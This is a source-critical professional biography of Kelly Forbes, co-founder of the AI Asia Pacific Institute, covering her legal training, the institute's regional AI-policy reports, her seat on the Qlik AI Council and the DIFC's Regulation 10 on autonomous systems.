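# Kelly Forbes, co-founder and executive director of the AI Asia Pacific Institute: a professional biography

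## Legal education and early career, from her speaker profiles

Kelly Forbes is a lawyer who co-founded and runs the AI Asia Pacific Institute (AIAPI), a non-profit that researches AI policy in the Asia-Pacific and brings governments and companies together on it. Her contributor's note at Tech Policy Press, *Kelly Forbes*, lists her as the institute's president and executive director. She is known mainly for that role and the conference talks and advisory seats that have come with it.

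Forbes works in AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, guidelines and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. These include binding rules that a state can enforce (hard law) and guidelines, principles and voluntary codes that carry no legal penalty (soft law). She trained in both common law and civil law. In common law, the tradition of England, Australia and Singapore, court decisions are a main source of law. Civil law, the tradition of Brazil and most of continental Europe, is based on comprehensive written codes.

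Almost all the public detail about that training comes from speaker-booking agencies, which write profiles to sell bookings. The fullest profile, by the British agency Champions Speakers, lists ten positions dated from 2012 to 2024 and four undated qualifications.

### Degrees and diplomas

The only full law degree on the list is a Bachelor of Laws from UNICURITIBA (Centro Universitário Curitiba), a private higher-education institution in Curitiba, the capital of the southern Brazilian state of Paraná. Law in Brazil is normally a five-year undergraduate course, and graduates must also pass the examination of the Brazilian bar, the Ordem dos Advogados do Brasil, before they can practise.

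Forbes studied equity at the University of Auckland in New Zealand. Equity is the body of rules that English judges developed alongside the common law to deal with trusts, fiduciary duties and remedies such as injunctions. Brazil's codes have no direct counterpart to it. Champions Speakers, a booking firm, lists "qualifications in Equity Law", while Motivational Speakers Agency, another booking firm, mentions only "studies". "Studies" is probably more accurate, since equity is usually a subject within a law degree and seldom a separate qualification.

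She has a Certificate of Proficiency in Law from Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane. New Zealand universities, including Auckland, use that title for individual courses that a student takes outside a degree. If the Queensland certificate is the same kind, she passed some law subjects there. Alternatively, whoever compiled the list may have attached the name of an Auckland qualification to the wrong university.

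The Graduate Diploma in Legal Practice is from the Australian National University in Canberra. Law graduates in Australia must complete practical training before a state or territory supreme court will admit them as lawyers, and a diploma of this type is one of the standard ways to do it. The training covers a solicitor's daily work, such as drafting documents, appearing in court and handling clients' money.

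Together the four items look like the route of someone with a foreign law degree who wants to practise in Australia. A state admissions board checks such a degree against eleven required areas of law, including equity, and tells the applicant which subjects to make up. The applicant must also complete practical training. None of the agencies offers this explanation, and AI Speakers Agency's *Kelly Forbes* gives a different order, with the Brazilian degree after the Auckland and Queensland study. That order may be a writer's mistake, since Champions Speakers has the same four items in the same sequence as a plain list, and someone turning such a list into a narrative could easily have made it chronological. Without dates, the order remains uncertain.

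### What "dual-qualified" covers

Most profiles of Forbes describe her as a lawyer qualified in both common and civil law. Development Asia's *Kelly Forbes*, on an events site of the Asian Development Bank, uses this phrase, as does APAFS's *22nd Annual Pacific Region Investment Conference* (2024), a notice for a meeting in Manila on fiduciary practice. Courts and bars admit lawyers to jurisdictions, and neither common law nor civil law is a jurisdiction, so the phrase doesn't establish that she is licensed to practise in two places.

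Forbes's profiles name no bar, court or year, while some other lawyers' biographies give more detail. Sessionize's *Kay Pang* describes a technology lawyer as "Dual-qualified in England & Wales and Singapore", so a reader could check the qualification in both places. International Bar Association's *Speaker details* for Caroline Berube, who runs a law firm in China and Singapore, lists civil law and common law degrees from McGill University in Montreal separately from admission to the New York and Singapore bars.

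The phrase is therefore good evidence of a claim about training, which the four qualifications support if the agencies have reported them correctly. Neither the phrase nor the qualifications show whether an Australian court or the Brazilian bar ever admitted her, or whether she now holds a practising certificate, the licence that an admitted lawyer in Australia has to keep renewing. The Canberra diploma makes an Australian admission plausible because it prepares graduates for admission, but it is only a condition of admission. Champions Speakers writes of her "having become qualified as a lawyer" in both traditions, whereas Motivational Speakers Agency says only that her early work "broadened her understanding" of the two systems. The rolls of the Australian courts and the register of the Brazilian bar would show whether she was admitted.

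### First jobs

The first job Champions Speakers lists for her is legal researcher at the State Revenue Office, in 2012. The agency does not name the state. Victoria and Tasmania both have a tax authority with that name, but Victoria is more likely because the list includes a Victorian post for the following year. Both offices collect taxes such as payroll tax, land tax and duty on property sales, so the work presumably had little to do with international law or AI.

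According to the same list, she was a legal assistant in 2015 at Norton Rose Fulbright, a large international commercial law firm with offices in Australia and Singapore. The agency does not say which office or practice group she worked in, or for how long. Legal assistants and legal researchers do not normally need to be admitted lawyers, so the two jobs do not indicate whether she was admitted.

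The next dated entry is 2020, when Champions Speakers says she began working at AIAPI. No employment is listed for the years in between, just before her move into AI. The agency also credits her with 15 years of work in the Asia-Pacific. Since the profile includes posts from 2024, those 15 years began in 2009 at the earliest, but her first dated job is from 2012. The agency may have left out some earlier work or counted the years loosely.

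### Offices in the International Law Association

The other early entries concern the International Law Association (ILA), a private association for the study of international law founded in Brussels in 1873. Its members come from legal practice, universities, government and the judiciary, with some from business. The ILA reported more than 4,300 members in 60 branches on a membership form for its Singapore branch. It has consultative status with several United Nations agencies, according to ILA Reporter's *About*, but it does not make law or license anyone. Lawyers who hold office in its chapters do so alongside their jobs.

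Champions Speakers lists Forbes as "Secretary & President" of the Victorian Chapter and gives only one date, 2013. The chapter was active that year. Monash University advertised the chapter's moot, a mock court competition for young lawyers and graduates, but did not name any officers.

The nearest record of the committee is from two years later. Asthana (2015), writing in *ILA Victoria* as the chapter's president, reported that David Chew had replaced Georgina Wu as secretary after Wu resigned, and thanked the departing officers for their help "over the last year and more". She did not mention Forbes. If Forbes was secretary in 2013, she had probably handed over by some point in 2014, and she was president either before or after Asthana.

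None of this contradicts the agency, and Chew's appointment supports it a little, since the chapter made him secretary early in his legal career. The presidency is harder to explain, because Asthana held it while she was a principal solicitor in the state government's legal office and chair of the international law section of the Law Institute of Victoria, whereas Forbes, by the agency's dates, had started as a legal researcher only the year before. Still, a chapter that loses three officers in a quarter to relocation and other work can promote people quickly, and "2013" may mark only the start of her time on the committee.

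The International Law Association's own pages do not settle the matter. For Australia, they list the current national officers but no past or state officers. ILA Victorian Chapter's *Victorian Chapter ILA (Australia Branch)*, an undated page on a ticketing site, describes the chapter as "newly founded". If the page is recent, the old chapter probably lapsed and a new one replaced it, and the names of earlier committees may survive only in private files.

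Champions Speakers lists Forbes as a founding member of the Singapore branch in 2015. *ASEAN Law and Policy*, from the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore, confirms at least the year, dating the branch's launch to 27 August 2015. In a seminar note from the following month, *Dispute Resolution in Inter-State & Investor-State Cases*, Liu (2015) writes that the idea for the branch came from Singapore's chief justice, Sundaresh Menon, and that a senior official of the Attorney-General's Chambers headed it.

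Liu identifies four people at the seminar as founding members: the academics Mahdev Mohan and Locknie Hsu, and the practitioners Lucy Reed and Loretta Malintoppi. Forbes is not among them, but this is very weak evidence that she wasn't a founding member, because Liu was only identifying people who spoke at one event. The note does show that the branch used the title "founding member" and that several people held it. Motivational Speakers Agency goes further and credits Forbes with "a pivotal role" as a founding member, but nothing in Liu's account supports that claim.

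### How far to trust the profiles

Three agencies give this same account, but they are best treated as a single source, perhaps a CV that Forbes or someone working for her supplied. All three list the same qualifications in the same order, and the same early posts. Champions Speakers and AI Speakers Agency have the same telephone number for bookings. Champions Speakers and Motivational Speakers Agency both misspell Auckland as "Aukland", which suggests copying.

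If the profiles are based on a CV, their plainer entries are somewhat more credible, since an agency trying to inflate a speaker's record would be unlikely to invent a job as a legal assistant or a certificate of proficiency. This reasoning doesn't extend to the praise. Champions Speakers opens by calling her "decorated" without naming any award or honour.

The Asian Development Bank's profile of Forbes, on Development Asia, is much shorter than the agencies' profiles. It mentions the dual qualification and "leadership roles" in the ILA but gives no degree, date or chapter name. The profile accompanies slides on AI in ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and Development Asia dates the slides to 24 September 2024. The bank is owned by governments and earns no fee from booking her, but organisers generally print the biography that a speaker sends them. The overlap with the agencies'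 profiles therefore suggests that Forbes has described herself consistently, not that the bank checked her record.

Two event biographies include details missing from the agencies' profiles. Informa's *Kelly Forbes*, for a technology fair in Singapore, and Singapore Technology Week's *Kelly Forbes*, for an event in October 2025, both credit her with certificates from the Australian National University and Harvard's John F. Kennedy School of Government. Their wording is almost identical, so they presumably draw on the same text. Neither organiser names the courses. The Australian certificate may be the legal practice diploma under a looser name. The Harvard one could be from one of the Kennedy School's many short executive courses. She may have taken it after the agencies wrote their pages, since they would have had good reason to advertise a Harvard connection if they knew of one.

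The least supported claim is that *Forbes*, the American business magazine, has recognised her work. Champions Speakers says the magazine, among unnamed others, recognised her "revolutionary work on AI frameworks and guidelines". AI Speakers Agency, which has the same telephone number as Champions Speakers, repeats the claim in milder words, and Motivational Speakers Agency omits it. Neither agency that makes the claim gives a headline, an author, a date or the name of a ranking. No matching article has been found, though her surname makes it hard to search for one. The biographies from the development bank, the conference organisers and Tech Policy Press don't include the claim either, although such notes usually mention press recognition. The magazine's website also publishes many outside contributors, so the recognition could be only a passing mention in someone's column.

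## The AI Asia Pacific Institute and its reports

Forbes moved from law into AI between 2015, when the speaker agencies place her at a law firm, and 2020, when they place her at the AI Asia Pacific Institute. She has not explained the change in any known interview. The earliest trace of the institute's own work is *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from about 2021 that invites visitors to take a survey and describes the institute's purpose as helping the region talk about AI.

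### Founding and titles

No source gives the date or place of the institute's registration, its legal form, its other founders or its funders. Fiji Global News calls it Singapore-based. In the 2023 edition of its annual report, the AI Asia Pacific Institute (2023) disclaimed liability on behalf of its "members and advisors", a phrase that would suit an association or a company limited by guarantee, both common forms for a non-profit. The acknowledgements list two interns, an academic editor and an advisory board but no sponsor, so the institute may have had very little money. The company and charity registers of Singapore and Australia would be the places to check.

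The speaker agencies say that the institute appointed Forbes executive director in 2020. Qlik, a data analytics company that she advises, calls her a co-founder. Both can be true, since founders usually appoint one another to a new organisation's offices, although "appointed" alone suggests that the institute already existed. Champions Speakers and AI Speakers Agency call her only executive director. Development Asia's page for a September 2024 talk calls her "President and Executive Director", as do Tech Policy Press and Informa. She may have become president when Peter Brimble arrived as vice president.

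### Peter Brimble and the change of purpose

Brimble, who also chairs the board, joined in 2023, after the institute was founded. According to Development Asia's *Peter Brimble*, he has worked for 35 years on industrial policy, foreign investment and private business in Asia. He held senior posts with the Asian Development Bank in Cambodia and Myanmar from 2010 to 2016, then led the DaNa Facility, a £25 million British aid programme for business and finance in Myanmar. Tech Policy Press's *Peter Brimble* lists small businesses and fragile states as his particular interests.

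He is both board chair and vice president, and Forbes is both executive director and president, so it is hard to tell which of them reports to the other. A board chair normally supervises an executive director, but a vice president ranks below a president.

The institute's stated purpose changed at about the time he arrived. In its 2023 report, the AI Asia Pacific Institute described its task as addressing the "social, legal and ethical risks" of AI through international cooperation. By 2024, Development Asia described Forbes as working to strengthen the economies of the Asia-Pacific through the responsible development and adoption of AI, and Tech Policy Press and Informa use nearly the same words. These descriptions allude to risk only through the word "responsible". Champions Speakers still describes her as educating society about AI's risks, presumably based on an older text.

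Brimble's career fits the new wording, but he may not have caused it. Development banks and economic ministries aim to promote growth, so an organisation that wants to work with them has good reason to put growth first. The wording has also changed more than the content. The 2023 report already told governments that AI offered "enormous opportunities", and Brimble was still warning in 2025 that it could widen inequality.

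### The Trustworthy AI series

The institute began publishing annual reports in 2021 under the title *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Asia-Pacific Region*. AI is trustworthy in this sense if it is lawful, ethical and technically robust, the three conditions that a European Union expert group set in 2019. The 2021 survey covered the state of such AI in the region, but its questions, sample and results have not been found.

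The third report, from late 2023, covers thirteen countries in about a page each. It is desk research that summarizes national strategies, laws, drafts and press reports. It does not score the countries or explain how the institute chose them. It relies for a ranking on the consultancy Oxford Insights, whose 2022 index of government readiness for AI placed Singapore, South Korea and Australia in the top ten and Cambodia 132nd of 181.

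Its main finding is that most governments in the region prefer soft law. The institute did not sort the thirteen countries into groups, but its country chapters bear the finding out:

| Position in 2023 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Binding rules written for AI, in force | China |
| Bills or draft decrees on AI | Philippines, South Korea, Thailand |
| Guidelines, strategies, draft standards and general law | Australia, Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, New Zealand, Singapore, Vietnam |

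China's rules covered recommendation algorithms from March 2022, synthetic media from January 2023 and generative AI from August 2023. Japan's economy ministry, by contrast, had declared in 2021 that binding requirements across all sectors were unnecessary for the time being. General law could still apply to AI companies. Australia's privacy regulator, for example, had used the Privacy Act against Clearview AI, which had collected people's photographs from social media without permission.

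However, "prefer" may be too strong a word. The AI Asia Pacific Institute itself observed that governments usually promote AI before they regulate it. If so, soft law is often just an early stage. Later events suggest the same. South Korea passed its AI law in December 2024, and Vietnam, which had only draft standards in 2023, passed one a year after South Korea did.

The report ends with four recommendations to governments. The first is to involve academics, companies and civil society in rule-making, for example by funding research on AI ethics. The second is to keep the public's trust by consulting on proposed rules, as Australia had just done, and by setting up ways to monitor compliance and assign responsibility. The third is to take part in international forums such as the Global Partnership on AI and learn from other countries' rules. The fourth is to expect to keep revising their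 own rules, and to leave room for self-regulation and for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision with relaxed requirements.

This is sensible advice, but it is the same for Singapore as for Cambodia. It also doesn't address when a government should move from guidelines to binding law, a question raised by the rest of the report.

According to the report, the two interns, Joseph Negrine and Ruby Liptak, researched and prepared it, and Wendy Bonython, an associate professor of law at Bond University in Australia, helped edit it. Forbes may well have planned or revised it, but the acknowledgements don't mention her, so it can't be counted as her writing. The production was hurried in places. For instance, endnote 48 refers back to a note 86 "above".

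On the risks of generative AI, the report cites the institute's own policy brief, presumably the briefing note that accompanied a series of podcast interviews on ChatGPT. The AI Asia Pacific Institute (2023) recruited well-known researchers for the series, including Stuart Russell, Toby Walsh, Pedro Domingos and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and hoped to use the interviews to develop recommendations for regulators. Floridi's interview, in May 2023, was the podcast's 47th episode.

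### The Pacific Islands report

For the fourth report in the series, the institute covered a smaller region and dropped "trustworthy" from the title. Singh, Forbes, Brimble and Ian Yihwan Cho wrote the report, *The State of Artificial Intelligence in the Pacific Islands*, which Singh (2025) summarises under the same title. Forbes is listed as an author of this report, unlike the 2023 one, though nothing shows which parts she wrote. It appeared in August 2024, according to Forsyth's (2025) slides for a conference on the Pacific. PINA, a Pacific news agency, explains that the report also covers Australia and New Zealand because of their part in the islands' aid and security.

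The authors reviewed AI projects, digital infrastructure and policy in 14 island countries and two French territories, French Polynesia and New Caledonia. They found no active AI strategy in any of them, few laws on data protection and little public awareness of AI.

They also used Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index. Fiji Global News reports that Fiji came 96th of 193 countries and that Nauru, the highest-placed island state, was 13.44 points behind New Zealand. Nauru has only about 12,000 people, so its lead may reflect how little data there is for very small states. The index also gives credit for having an AI strategy, so the islands' low scores partly reflect their lack of strategies and are not entirely separate evidence.

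The case studies suggest that there was little AI to review. In Fiji, the UN Capital Development Fund and Tractable, a British company, were introducing an app that assesses storm damage from residents' photographs. The other two cases that Singh describes are the Australian government's six-month trial of Microsoft's generative AI and an International Monetary Fund method for tracking the islands' trade by satellite, neither of which involves an island government or business adopting AI.

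The authors do see one benefit in starting late, which is that the islands can pick the best of American, Chinese and European practice. The Strategist's *Australia and the EU should work with the South Pacific on AI* quotes this "late-mover advantage" to argue for rights-based AI rules. But choosing well among the three systems takes lawyers and technical staff, which the islands are short of.

The report proposes a Pacific Islands AI Technical Assistance Facility to address the shortage. Its specialists would help governments write AI strategies and align their regulations with one another's. The facility would also arrange regional projects and train people.

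In July 2025, no island country had yet published a national AI strategy, although Fiji and Papua New Guinea were working on theirs, according to *Bridging the divide* (2025), a Devpolicy Blog post by Brimble and the technology policy researcher David Hua. There was still no regional body dedicated to AI either.

Fiji has gone furthest. It launched an AI Hub in 2024 to bring together training, resources and partnerships, and its cabinet has approved a National Digital Strategy for 2025–2030 that includes AI. East Asia Forum's *Pacific island nations must reboot regional AI leadership* adds that AI is a pillar of the national development plan and that the accounting firm KPMG has promised 40 jobs at an AI centre in Suva.

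In *Leading the Pacific Islands*, a chapter for the International Science Council, Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid (2026) write that Fiji still lacks laws specific to AI, high-performance computing and a dedicated budget for AI research, and that many graduates leave to work abroad. Forbes is the chapter's first author, so it is a better guide to her views than the unsigned reports. She and her co-authors think the hub and the digital strategy mark a shift from donors' projects to national planning, but they warn that the effort may stall without steady funding.

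Their evidence is mostly news reports and announcements, which suits a survey of plans better than an assessment of results. For example, the statement that Tractable's app cuts insurance settlements from months to days is based on the company's own 2022 announcement. Four of the reference links contain a tag that ChatGPT adds to pages it recommends, so the authors probably used it to find some of their sources.

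Nobody appears to have set up the technical assistance facility. Forbes and colleagues don't mention it, even where they call on Pacific states to pool their expertise. The nearest equivalent is a project described in *Promoting safe, responsible and effective AI in the Pacific and Southeast Asia*, by the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. The institute's project with Australia's foreign ministry aims to find out what governments in the two regions want from AI and what stands in their way. That overlaps with the facility's purpose, but a study of needs provides much less than a standing staff of advisers would.

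Amanda Watson, a reader of the Devpolicy article who has studied mobile networks in Papua New Guinea, questioned whether Pacific countries needed separate AI strategies or could add AI to their existing digital strategies. She also noted Pacific scholars' concerns about AI's effect on local languages and knowledge. The institute agreed in principle that broader policies could include AI, but replied that a separate strategy would be easier to update because the technology changes so fast. It cited ASEAN, which had extended its AI guide in January 2025 to cover generative AI.

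Fiji has so far done roughly what Watson suggested, by putting AI into a general digital strategy and a development plan. This slightly weakens the report's main finding, because a country without an AI strategy can still have a policy on AI.

Other writers have mostly repeated the report's conclusions without testing them. East Asia Forum closely follows the report's diagnosis and supports the idea of a facility. Forsyth lists the same obstacles and attributes them to the "AI Pacific Institute".

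### The LinkedIn study of ASEAN jobs

At a green jobs forum in Putrajaya, Malaysia, in August 2025, Brimble presented a study of ASEAN's labour market that the institute had carried out with LinkedIn. Free Malaysia Today's *Over half of Asean jobs will be affected by AI* (2025) reports him as saying that AI would significantly affect between 54% and 59% of the region's jobs. The article adds that these jobs would be "augmented, disrupted or insulated", which can't be quite right, because AI hardly affects an insulated job.

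"Augmented", "disrupted" and "insulated" are LinkedIn's own categories, which LinkedIn (2024) used in slides for the Asian Development Bank to divide workers by gender and generation. LinkedIn sorts jobs by the skills they use. An augmented job uses many skills that generative AI can replicate, but also many that it can't, such as managing people. In a disrupted job, AI can replicate most of the important skills. An insulated job needs few skills that AI can replicate.

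The 54–59% is therefore most likely the augmented and disrupted jobs added together. An earlier estimate by the consultancy Access Partnership supports this reading. *Understanding how AI impacts jobs and skills in ASEAN* put the affected share of Southeast Asia's workforce at 57%, or 164 million people, and counted women and young workers in roles "augmented or disrupted" by generative AI. The institute's own calculation has not been found, so the range could reflect differences between countries or between assumptions.

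The data are a bigger problem. Suresh (2024), writing in *ASEAN Workforce Trends* as LinkedIn's head of public policy for Southeast Asia, put the company's ASEAN membership at more than 60 million. Access Partnership's figures imply a workforce of about 288 million, so LinkedIn's members would be roughly a fifth of it, even if all of them had jobs. They are also unrepresentative, because office workers are far more likely to have a profile than farmers or market traders, and generative AI has the most uses in office work. Unless the institute corrected for this, its figure is too high for the workforce as a whole. Brimble also spoke at the forum about the high exposure to AI of informal workers, the group on which LinkedIn has the least data.

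The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, has since estimated that generative AI could reshape the jobs of nearly one in four ASEAN workers, according to Eco-Business' *Women, young workers to be hardest hit by AI disruption in Asean*. That is less than half the institute's share. The two organisations may use different thresholds for exposure, which would explain some of the gap. But the ILO (2026) also checked recent employment in the most exposed occupations for early effects, and it used the phrase "limited disruption" in its title.

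The institute's boldest claim was that two-thirds of Generation Z workers in ASEAN would see their jobs change within a year, a period that ended in August 2026. An exposure measure can't support that timeframe because it covers what AI could do in a job, not when an employer will use it. The timeframe may have come from a separate survey or a loose summary of the talk.

Brimble's recommendations are sounder, because they would make sense whether the figure was 25% or 55%. He called for better internet connections, training from school through to vocational college, and recognition of skills across borders. He also wanted workforce policy to take account of women and young people, and training to combine AI with skills for green industries. Free Malaysia Today names only the institute and LinkedIn as authors of the study, and Forbes's part in it is unknown.

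### Work for other organisations

The institute has made other contributions to outside bodies' reports, but only the Fiji chapter has Forbes's name on it. *Responsible AI in Southeast Asia* (Gonzalez, Kaul, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a research brief backed by the United States Agency for International Development, relied on the institute for its account of ASEAN's plans on generative AI. ASEAN's committee on science and technology was looking for gaps in law and policy and aimed to finish a discussion paper in early 2024. The brief's source was draft reading material for a workshop, which the institute had shared in December 2023. The institute was evidently close to ASEAN's work by then, but the citation does not show whether ASEAN had hired it or who wrote the draft.

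*AI for All* (2026), a toolkit for governments planning AI training, lists the institute among 15 contributing organisations, alongside Microsoft and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, but does not specify what any of them did. AVPN, a network of social investors in Asia, wrote the toolkit with Access Partnership, which consulted companies, academics and non-profits in June and July 2025. The institute may have played only a small part, perhaps just as one of those consulted.

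## Advisory posts, editorial work and public speaking

Forbes's best-documented post outside the institute is her seat on the Qlik AI Council, a panel of outside advisers to the data analytics company Qlik. Her biographies also list roles on a data protection committee in Dubai and the board of an academic journal, as well as some guest lecturing.

### The Qlik AI Council

Qlik (2024) announced the council on 24 January 2024 with four members. The other three were Nina Schick, an author who advises companies on generative AI; Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a non-profit that evaluates algorithms and once led Twitter's machine learning ethics team; and Michael Bronstein, a professor of AI at Oxford. Qlik presented Forbes as the member with experience of governments and AI policy in the Asia-Pacific. It still counted her as a member in 2026.

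The council's original remit was to guide Qlik's research and development, inform its product plans, make sure that customers used its AI responsibly, and teach its managers and staff about AI. According to Qlik's web page for the council, members also advise customers and partners, including on new legislation.

Qlik has not said that the council can delay or block a product, so "watchdog" is too strong a word for it. SiliconANGLE's *Qlik AI Council sets the bar for ethical, human-centered AI* (2025) uses the word in paraphrasing Schick. There is also no public example of Qlik changing a product on the council's advice. When an interviewer for theCUBE (2025), SiliconANGLE's video channel, asked what the council did, Forbes said it worked closely with Qlik's team on guidance, safeguards and "the right foundations" for adopting AI. Advisers often have to keep their advice confidential, so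 the lack of examples doesn't mean the council has no influence.

Qlik has not disclosed whether it pays the members. It probably does, because companies commonly pay outside advisers in fees or shares, and the four members have other jobs and have served for more than two years.

In January 2026, Qlik appointed a fifth member to the council, Mark Relph, a director at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Relph works on bringing data and AI products to market and is the only member employed by a large technology supplier. By then Qlik was describing the council's work more modestly, as practical guidance for organisations that want to use AI. It no longer mentioned guiding research and development, although it still said that outside expertise shaped its products.

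Forbes's clearest statement as a member appeared in a press release Qlik issued on 9 April 2026, ahead of its annual conference. "Policy fragmentation is becoming an operating reality for global companies," she said. She said countries were moving at different speeds and expected different things of companies on transparency, oversight, acceptable use and the effects of AI on workers. She advised companies to treat coordination and adaptability as core capabilities from the start.

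The diagnosis is sound, and her institute's 2023 survey of AI rules in the region supports it, but the advice is much vaguer. Forbes presumably means that a company should follow the rules in all its markets together and design systems it can change country by country, instead of building for one market and adapting later. She did not explain how to do this, or when it would be cheaper to apply the strictest country's rules everywhere.

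This was also publicity for Qlik's products. In the same press release, Qlik promised new products for "sovereignty-ready deployment", and it later launched an AI Sovereignty Initiative that offers customers control over where they keep their data and how they govern it. Companies worried about conflicting national rules are obvious customers for that. The council's statement the previous year also led into a pitch for Qlik's platform. In that statement, Qlik (2025) argued that companies can't expand their use of AI unless people trust it, and quoted the other three council members but not Forbes.

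### The Dubai advisory committee

Forbes's other advisory post is with the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a financial free zone with its own commercial and data protection law. Development Asia and Singapore Technology Week describe her as a member of the DIFC's advisory committee on personal data in "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems". The phrase comes from the title of Regulation 10, which took effect on 1 September 2023 and was among the first rules in the United Arab Emirates to mention AI.

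Data protection law usually places the main duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data is used. Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023) explains that it may be impossible to establish who has such control over an AI system. Regulation 10 therefore assigns duties based on authority and benefit. Under AGORA's *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10* (2023), a "deployer" is anyone who directs a system or benefits from its output, even if another company hosts it and chooses its purposes. The deployer has the duties of a controller. An "operator" runs the system for the deployer and has the duties of a processor, a party that handles data on someone else's behalf. If a bank in the DIFC hires a software company to run a credit-scoring model that the software company built, the bank is the deployer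 and the software company is the operator.

The bank or the software company must notify people when they first use the system. The notice must explain whether the system can process their data for purposes that no human has set, and how that affects their legal rights. It must also describe the system's output, its safeguards and any codes or certifications behind its design. People affected by the system can ask for evidence that it requests human intervention when its processing might discriminate against them. A company may redact this evidence to protect its intellectual property, but the centre's Commissioner of Data Protection can demand the full version.

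A system in commercial use may set its own purposes only within principles and limits that people have defined. High-risk processing includes any use of new technology that materially increases the risk to people's rights. For this processing, people must define or approve every purpose. The deployer or operator must also appoint an Autonomous Systems Officer, whose role resembles that of a data protection officer, and the system must meet the Commissioner's audit and certification requirements.

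High-risk commercial use is unlawful until the Commissioner has set those requirements. According to Waystone's *September 2024 WCS Middle East RegulatUpdate* (2024), the Commissioner did not publish a certification framework until September 2024. On a literal reading, the centre therefore banned all such use for a year, and the people working on certification were deciding when the ban would end.

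In DIFC's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024 Entry Form* (2024), Lori Baker, the centre's director of data protection, wrote that the advisory committee recommends improvements to the regulation and its guidance. She cited the accreditation and certification process as an example, and said the committee would help define the new officer's job. Baker had reason to present the work favourably in an award entry, but the framework did appear a few months later.

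Accreditation here means the Commissioner approves organisations to certify other companies' systems. Few seem to have applied. In November 2025, White Label Consultancy was still the only approved certifier from outside the centre, according to *A closer look at Regulation 10 (including certification requirements)* (2025), Pinsent Masons' notice for a webinar the two firms were giving together.

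The committee has also been developing an "accelerator", a platform where companies can test whether their systems comply. DIFC Innovation Hub's undated event page, *Reg 10 Accelerator Workshop*, records 99 people at a session to try it out.

Forbes's own contribution to any of this is unknown. Baker named no individual members, only the International Association of Privacy Professionals, two privacy think tanks and other countries' data protection authorities. She didn't mention the AI Asia Pacific Institute, but made clear her list was incomplete. No membership list from the DIFC has been found, so the evidence for Forbes's seat is her own biographies. The claim is still probably true, because it is specific and the DIFC could easily contradict it. She presumably joined between September 2023, when the regulation took effect, and September 2024, the date of the talk that accompanies her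 Development Asia biography.

In June 2026, DIFC (2026) proposed amendments and invited comments until 18 July. *AI and Data Privacy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hadef & Partners, describes them as refinements that don't change how responsibility is divided between deployers and operators. The amendments would add safety, including protection from physical harm, to the five concepts that system design must already follow: ethics, fairness, transparency, security and accountability. Autonomous Systems Officers would need more technical expertise, so a company could no longer assume that its data protection officer was qualified for the role. Companies that don't need such an officer would still have to make someone responsible for compliance.

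Two of the proposals are relevant to the committee's work. A new Regulation 11 would let the Commissioner recognise outside certification schemes, which could make up for the shortage of local certifiers. Where no suitable code or certification exists for a system, the Commissioner "and any relevant advisory body" could ask for an impact assessment or convene a group to review it. If that body is the current committee, its members would move from advising on rules to examining particular companies' systems.

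An August 2026 post on Noqta's company blog, *Dubai's DIFC Tightens AI Data Rules as Regulation 10 Enters Full Enforcement*, reported that the amendments had not yet been enacted. No known report shows that the DIFC has adopted them since.

Regulation 10 is also a small-scale response to the policy fragmentation that Forbes described for Qlik. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) traces the regulation's concepts to OECD guidelines and to British and European data protection law. Baker called the result a "plug and play" environment, in which companies can build on any reasonable framework they already follow. This saves them some duplicate work, but they must still meet the centre's own requirements on notices, registers and certification.

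### *AI and Ethics* and Bond University

According to Champions Speakers, Forbes joined the founding review board of *AI and Ethics* in 2020, the year Springer Nature launched the academic journal, and joined its editorial board in 2023. AI Speakers Agency lists the editorial post in the headline of her profile, next to her job at the institute.

Reviewers advise the editors on whether to publish submitted papers. Depending on the journal, editorial board members may manage the review of papers in their field, review occasionally, or mainly lend their names. Neither agency describes what Forbes does. None of her listed qualifications is a research degree, but the journal covers regulation and policy as well as philosophy, so a lawyer who works on AI policy would be a reasonable choice. The dates also fit, since a new journal needs reviewers before its first issue. The journal's past and present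 lists of board members would confirm both posts.

Champions Speakers also lists her as a guest lecturer at Bond University in Queensland, Australia, in 2020. The agency gives no subject or department, but law is a fair guess because Wendy Bonython, who helped edit the institute's 2023 report, is an associate professor of law at Bond. Bonython's connection to the institute also makes the lecturing a little more credible, but it dates from three years later.

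### Talks and articles

For much of Forbes's public speaking, the only record found is a title or a biography. Her slides for the Asian Development Bank's session of 24 September 2024, "The Responsible Use and Development of AI in Asean", have not been found. Tech Policy Press lists her as a contributor, but none of her articles for it have been found. Informa advertised her as a speaker at the AI Summit Singapore in May 2026 but did not give her topic.

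Her arguments are easier to follow in two panel discussions on theCUBE at Qlik's annual conferences. The channel was a paid media partner of the conferences but says Qlik had no editorial control. The interviewers asked friendly questions and did not press the speakers for evidence.

In June 2024, Forbes argued that AI should go to "sectors that really matter", giving climate change as an example, according to SiliconANGLE's *Qlik Council looks to accelerate responsible adoption of enterprise AI* (2024). She said that there was very little time left to meet sustainability goals and that AI could speed up the work. She probably meant the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which have a 2030 deadline. In the published remarks, she did not say which uses of AI would do this, or weigh the benefit against the electricity AI consumes.

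A year later, she talked mostly about employees. She cited a recent study, without naming it, that compared organisations that trained their staff when they introduced AI with organisations that did not. By her account, those that did not became less efficient, because employees who feared for their jobs resisted the technology or never learned to use it well. She connected this with human oversight, a common requirement in AI rules, because people can only oversee a system properly if they know how to use it.

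The point about oversight holds whatever the study found, and it is more useful to a regulator than the efficiency claim. A company can comply on paper by having an employee approve each decision, but this achieves little if the employee can't recognise a bad one. The efficiency claim is harder to assess without the study. Organisations that train their staff may also be better managed in other ways, so training may not account for the whole difference.

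Earlier in the same panel, Forbes said that people's response to AI mattered more than its effects on them, and that those who learned alongside it would thrive. This is too optimistic for workers in what LinkedIn calls "disrupted" jobs, whose main skills AI can replicate. Learning to use AI may help a worker keep such a job, but an employer that needs half as many people will still cut posts, however well trained its staff are.

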